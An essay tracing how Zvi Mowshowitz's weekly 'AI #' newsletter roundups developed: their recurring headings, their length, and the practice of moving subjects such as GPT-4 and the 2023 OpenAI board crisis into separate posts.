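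Mowshowitz added that history supports Jones less than Jones thought. Richer countries divided up most of the world, and Mowshowitz was writing from New York, where newcomers with better technology had displaced the native population. In his view, poor countries are safer today because many states have nuclear weapons, no single power dominates, and conquest is not very profitable. Jones replied to another critic that attempts to exterminate whole groups had almost always failed. This did not reassure Mowshowitz, because the attackers had failed for lack of ability.

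The researcher Jacob Buckman argued instead that superintelligence would need a breakthrough that nobody could usefully prepare for, so there was little point in worrying beforehand. Mowshowitz replied that if nobody can prepare for a breakthrough that might kill everyone, people should try to prevent it. This was his best reply in the section, because he accepted Buckman's premise.

Mowshowitz was no less critical under the milder heading. He accused one writer of "intelligence denialism" and wrote that he could not even process some of Jones's claims, though he also offered Jones a discussion in good faith. In early 2024, a commenter on *AI #49* listed Mowshowitz with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, religion and luddism as sources of credible-sounding arguments, and asked for empirical measurements instead.

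### The lighter side

The last section is for jokes. Many of them are also about extinction, so the section is lighter mainly in tone. In AI #13, a computer scientist's ten-year-old tries to trap ChatGPT in the liar paradox. In another item, the writer recalls that Zeus decided not to have a child with Thetis after hearing that it would overthrow him, and thinks it would be embarrassing if humanity showed less self-control than Zeus.

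### How the headings changed

| Heading in AI #13 | Earliest form | In use by | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Models Offer Mundane Utility | Mundane Utility | AI #1 | Full wording in AI #2 |
| Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility | Same | April 2023 | Absent from AI #11 |
| Fun With Image, Sound and Video Generation | Fun With Image Generation | AI #3 | Sound added in AI #5, video in AI #6 |
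| Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon | Botpocalypse Soon? | AI #1 | Deepfaketown added in AI #2, moved to the front in AI #3 |
| They Took Our Jobs | They Took Our Jobs! | AI #1 | Exclamation mark dropped by AI #3 |
| Introducing | Same | AI #11 | – |
| In Other AI News | In Other AI News This Week | AI #1 | Combined with speculation in AI #4 |
| Quiet Speculations | Same | AI #6 | – |
| Rhetorical Innovation | Same | AI #13 | – |
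| The Quest for Sane Regulation Otherwise | The Quest for Sane Regulation | AI #11 | "Otherwise" added beside the OpenAI section |
| People Are Worried About AI Killing Us | People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone | AI #6 | "Everyone" became "Us" |
| Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Us | Bad Don't-Kill-Everyone-ism Takes Ho! | AI #1 | "Other People Are Not Worried" in AI #11 |
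| The Lighter Side | Same | AI #2 | – |

### Regular readers and newcomers

After the uneven first weeks, publication also became regular. In the exactly 192 weeks from AI #5 on 30 March 2023 to AI #197 on 3 December 2026, Mowshowitz published 192 more issues. He may still have published some a day or two early or late, but he must have made up for any week he missed.

Because the roundup comes out every week, fixed headings save regular readers a lot of time. They can go straight to "Introducing" for new tools, or skip the two sections on who is worried if they are tired of arguments about extinction. In AI #4, Zvi recommended the section of miscellaneous news as generally worth a quick look, but readers could apply that advice to later issues only if they had a similar section.

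Newcomers have to learn the vocabulary first, but the recurring headings are probably not the hardest part. Most make sense after one reading, often with help from the short descriptions beside them. The description for "Deepfaketown Right Now" mentions a large momentary drop in the stock market. The one for the section on mundane utility, "Small steps", is less informative.

Jokes written for a single issue are harder to understand, because readers see them only once. "The Senator From East Virginia Worries About AI" is about an article by Rand Paul, who represents Kentucky, and neither the description nor the section explains the name. Other descriptions assume readers know who Davidad is. Someone who opened AI #13 after hearing about the fake Pentagon picture could find the right section quickly, but would have had trouble guessing the subject of several others.

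The "Mundane utility" heading was still the first section after the contents in *AI #21*, from July 2023. By 2026 other people were using the phrase too. The show notes for *Pick Your Poison*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Mowshowitz, describe the opening as a "mundane utility check". His answer had changed since his previous appearance because AI editing was finally good enough. In *AI #3*, he had called AI useless for helping with his writing.

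## Length, and what was moved into separate posts

The issues were very long, so readers also needed a way to skip. The Substack text of AI #4, without its comments, has about 172,000 characters, or roughly 28,600 words at six characters a word, including spaces and punctuation.

| Issue | Characters | Estimated words | Days of news | Words per day of news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI #1 | 104,500 | 17,400 | 7 | 2,500 |
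| AI #3 | 101,400 | 16,900 | 7 | 2,400 |
| AI #4 | 171,800 | 28,600 | 12 | 2,400 |
| AI #5 | 78,500 | 13,100 | 9 | 1,500 |

These estimates are a little low. They leave out the text of the many tweets Mowshowitz included as screenshots. Words in a few short samples from AI #3 and AI #4 also averaged only 5.5 characters, which would put AI #4 at about 31,000 words.

AI #4 was long, but it covered twelve days, including the release of GPT-4, and Mowshowitz wrote no more per day of news than he had for AI #3. For AI #5 he wrote about 40% less per day, even though it wasn't a quiet week, probably mainly because he had already covered several of the biggest stories in separate posts.

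In AI #4, Zvi joked about the length of his posts. OpenAI was offering some developers a version of GPT-4 that could take in 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. He looked forward to using it for editing, and wrote that it would hold the first third of the first *Harry Potter* novel or "half of one of these posts". At the usual rough figure of four characters per token, it would hold 132,000 characters, which is 77% of AI #4 and more than the whole of any other issue in the table. "Half" would be right only if the screenshots in AI #4 contained another 92,000 characters.

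### Advice to skip, and attempts to cut

Zvi used the phrase "Long Post is Long" twice in the points of order in AI #1, first to advise readers to skip around and then to explain why he was leaving things out. He shortened another writer's collection of examples of Sydney's behaviour, and again told readers to move on if the examples began to blur together.

Two weeks later, Zvi called AI #3 "another giant post" and warned that he would have to learn to make "deeper cuts" if the pace of news did not slow. The next issue was about 70% longer, and in it he told readers there was "no shame in skipping around".

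Zvi tried to spend fewer words on bad arguments about extinction. In AI #3, he thought he had covered most of the classic ones, and he included a draft list that he hoped to turn into a numbered reference. One entry was the argument that a language model only produces words, and words can't hurt anyone. He included an argument only if someone was actually making it in 2023. He cut a long reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker from AI #4 because he decided Pinker's comments did not deserve a response.

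But he also had a reason to keep explaining things at length, even though a numbered list would have saved space. In the same issue, he responded to a podcast conversation between the musician Grimes and two pseudonymous enthusiasts for faster AI development. One of them had called GPT something like humanity's inner consciousness. Mowshowitz replied that he could predict what a horse would do without being the horse's inner consciousness. He hoped that attempting such explanations every week would teach him how to get through to people like these.

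Readers' comments on the length were mostly kind. One had read all of *AI #1* and thanked Mowshowitz for being so comprehensive. A reader of *AI #5* was "continually disappointed" by other news sources and offered to run his prompts through ChatGPT plug-ins that few people could use yet. In November, a commenter on *AI #37* thought the posts were getting fewer likes than before but still found them great for keeping up. People who comment on posts this long probably don't mind the length, so we can't tell from their comments how many others stopped reading.

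The Substack reader who had compared AI #1 with Katelyn Jetelina's newsletter made the clearest request for something shorter. This reader also wanted "good consumable essays", such as one explaining that a machine that completes text might not differ much in practice from an intelligent one. A roundup is poorly suited to this because anyone sharing it for one argument also shares twenty other sections.

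Mowshowitz answered few comments directly. In the comments on AI #3, he explained that his backlog was too large and that he would rather put good answers into a future post than write them twice. This gave him more to fit into later issues.

Zvi also got better at telling readers what to skip. In *AI #27*, at the end of August, he bolded the most important sections in the contents and linked to an audio version. In *AI #44*, in late December, he described the section on a United Nations report with "UN says UN things, most of you can skip this." This is more useful than general advice to skip around, because readers can act on it without opening the section.

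### How subjects left the roundup

Mowshowitz began moving material into separate posts in the week of AI #2, when he published practical advice for people worried about AI. In AI #3, he said he wanted to do this more often, and asked readers to tell him if they wanted to link to a particular section so that he could consider publishing it separately.

Mowshowitz already had one candidate for a separate post, the section on the Waluigi Effect. He had condensed it from someone else's post and thought it would be good to condense it again. He would treat the version in the roundup as a draft and publish the section on its own once he was satisfied with it.

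With AI #5 he worked in the opposite order. Earlier on the day of the roundup, Zvi wrote a separate post about an open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the roundup he linked to that post and to his response to the economist Tyler Cowen, who wanted people to go ahead and build more advanced AI. He put off two subjects until the following week: an article in *Time* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the letter did not go far enough, and Yudkowsky's appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast.

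Mowshowitz still used the roundup for anything he had missed in a separate post. He hadn't got to an objection by the writer Jon Stokes in time for the post on the letter, so he answered it in AI #5. Stokes argued that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no clear meaning because nobody had defined what makes one model more powerful than another. Mowshowitz replied that a rule could use a model's measured success at predicting the next word, or a formula based on computing power, data and model size, or could simply cap each of those three. He accepted that developers would find other ways to improve their systems, but thought a cap would still make things much safer.

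Stokes's question is central to whether a pause could work, and Mowshowitz had a good answer to it, but his separate post on the letter does not include the exchange. Moving a subject into its own post made his main argument easier to find, but it also made it harder to find everything he had written on that subject.

The practice continued in April with *On AutoGPT*, a post about a program that lets GPT-4 set its own tasks. By the end of that month, Mowshowitz was listing the split-off posts at the top of the roundup. He continued to discuss a subject in the roundup after giving it its own post. In that late-April issue, he wrote that a senior engineer's account of their job had made him think programs like AutoGPT would need better underlying models before they became much of a worry.

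By December, Zvi could give a quick verdict in the introduction and put the detail elsewhere. In *AI #43*, he was underwhelmed by an OpenAI paper on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. He was more excited by the company's Preparedness Framework, its plan for dealing with dangerous abilities in future models, and wrote that he had taken "a deep dive" into it.

### GPT-4 and the OpenAI board

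Mowshowitz covered the release of GPT-4, one of the year's biggest stories, inside the roundup. Nine of the 33 sections in AI #4 were about it, with five on the announcement and OpenAI's safety paper and four on what the model could and could not do.

Some of this could easily have been a separate post, which would have been easier to cite than one section of a 29,000-word roundup. Zvi noticed from OpenAI's charts that GPT-4's confidence in its answers had originally been a good guide to whether they were right, and that training on human ratings had made it a worse one. The model's errors now resembled those people make when they think in rough categories such as "plausible" and "probably". He wanted an interface that coloured each claim by the model's original confidence, so that users would know what to check. He also predicted that the same training would strengthen other human errors,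 such as the sunk-cost fallacy, and suggested that researchers test this by comparing the two versions of the model.

The other story began on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The following Monday, Zvi's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* set out what people knew so far. The board had said Altman was "not consistently candid" with it, but had given no details. It had given Microsoft one minute's warning. By Monday morning, OpenAI had its second new chief executive in three days, and Microsoft had announced it would hire Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a member of the board, said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and joined 504 of the company's 770 employees in a letter telling the board to resign.

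Mowshowitz promised to stick to the key facts and leave most reactions for later. He mostly did, though he called the removal "massively botched" and the newest chief executive, Emmett Shear, "a truly excellent pick". One reader, who had followed him since his Covid posts, found the result more informative than any press coverage they had read.

On Wednesday, Mowshowitz tried to explain the events in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (Zvi, 2023). OpenAI had agreed overnight to bring Altman back under a new initial board. Mowshowitz described it as a fight for control of the company, which he thought Altman had started. A third post, *OpenAI: Altman Returns*, followed. By the end of the month, he had named the next roundup, *AI #40*, after an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. By then, readers were arguing in the comments about whether people should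 merge with AI.

Judging by the dates, the first of these posts was probably separate because it was urgent, not because it was long. The board story changed several times in one weekend, and a list of facts from Monday would have been out of date by the next roundup, due on Thursday 23 November. The post has only about 2,600 words, less than a tenth of AI #4, and would have fitted easily into a roundup. By contrast, OpenAI had published its GPT-4 announcement and safety paper together, so readers lost little by waiting a week for Mowshowitz's comments.

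His coverage of other OpenAI news supports this. He covered the company's developer conference in the roundup in early November, and the *New York Times* lawsuit against it in AI #44, published the day after the newspaper sued. In September 2024, he opened AI #83 with OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit board's control of the company. Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman during the crisis, resigned the day the plan became known. Both stories were at least as important as many subjects that got their own posts, but a roundup was due within a day. Mowshowitz was also in the middle of a series about the statistician Nate Silver, which he joked about interrupting. When news broke just before a Thursday, the roundup was probably the quickest place to publish it.

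The other main reason for separate posts was probably to have a lasting link, especially for *The Battle of the Board*. Mowshowitz had given this reason himself when he offered to separate sections of AI #3. In March 2024, he wrote in *OpenAI: The Board Expands* that he still believed his account of the crisis was broadly accurate. He sent readers to *The Battle of the Board* for his main argument and to the other two posts for more detail. If he had covered the crisis only in roundups, he would have had to send them to sections of several long issues.

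A separate post also gives readers one place to add what they learn later. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* posted new reporting from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the commenter, Sutskever had seen executives discuss getting rid of the company's associations with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, about two days before the dismissal. On a roundup, this comment would have been mixed in with arguments about the week's other news.

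Experience may explain part of the difference. In March, Mowshowitz had been writing the series for a month and had moved very little into separate posts. By November he had been splitting off posts for eight months, and he might have treated GPT-4 differently if it had come out then.

### Later issues

In April 2025, *AI #110* listed three separate posts under its contents heading, in a line beginning "Also this week". They covered image generation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and new information about OpenAI's 2023 board crisis. The third was the twelfth in a numbered series about OpenAI. The roundup still had a weekly deadline. The American government had announced new tariffs the day before, and Mowshowitz considered waiting for the stock market to open to learn more, but published anyway.

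The roundup stayed long even with subjects moved into separate posts. *AI #117* (Zvi, 2025) covered, among other things, a chip deal with Gulf states and OpenAI's purchase of a device company, and its audio version lasts 119 minutes. At 150 words a minute, that is nearly 18,000 words, about the same as *AI #1*. Moving subjects out seems to have made room for more news.

In August 2025, Mowshowitz split AI #131 into two shorter posts, which did not reduce the total length. By AI #194, in November 2026, the contents included entries beginning "Briefly on" for subjects that already had full posts. People who read only the roundup could read the short version there and decide whether to read the full post.
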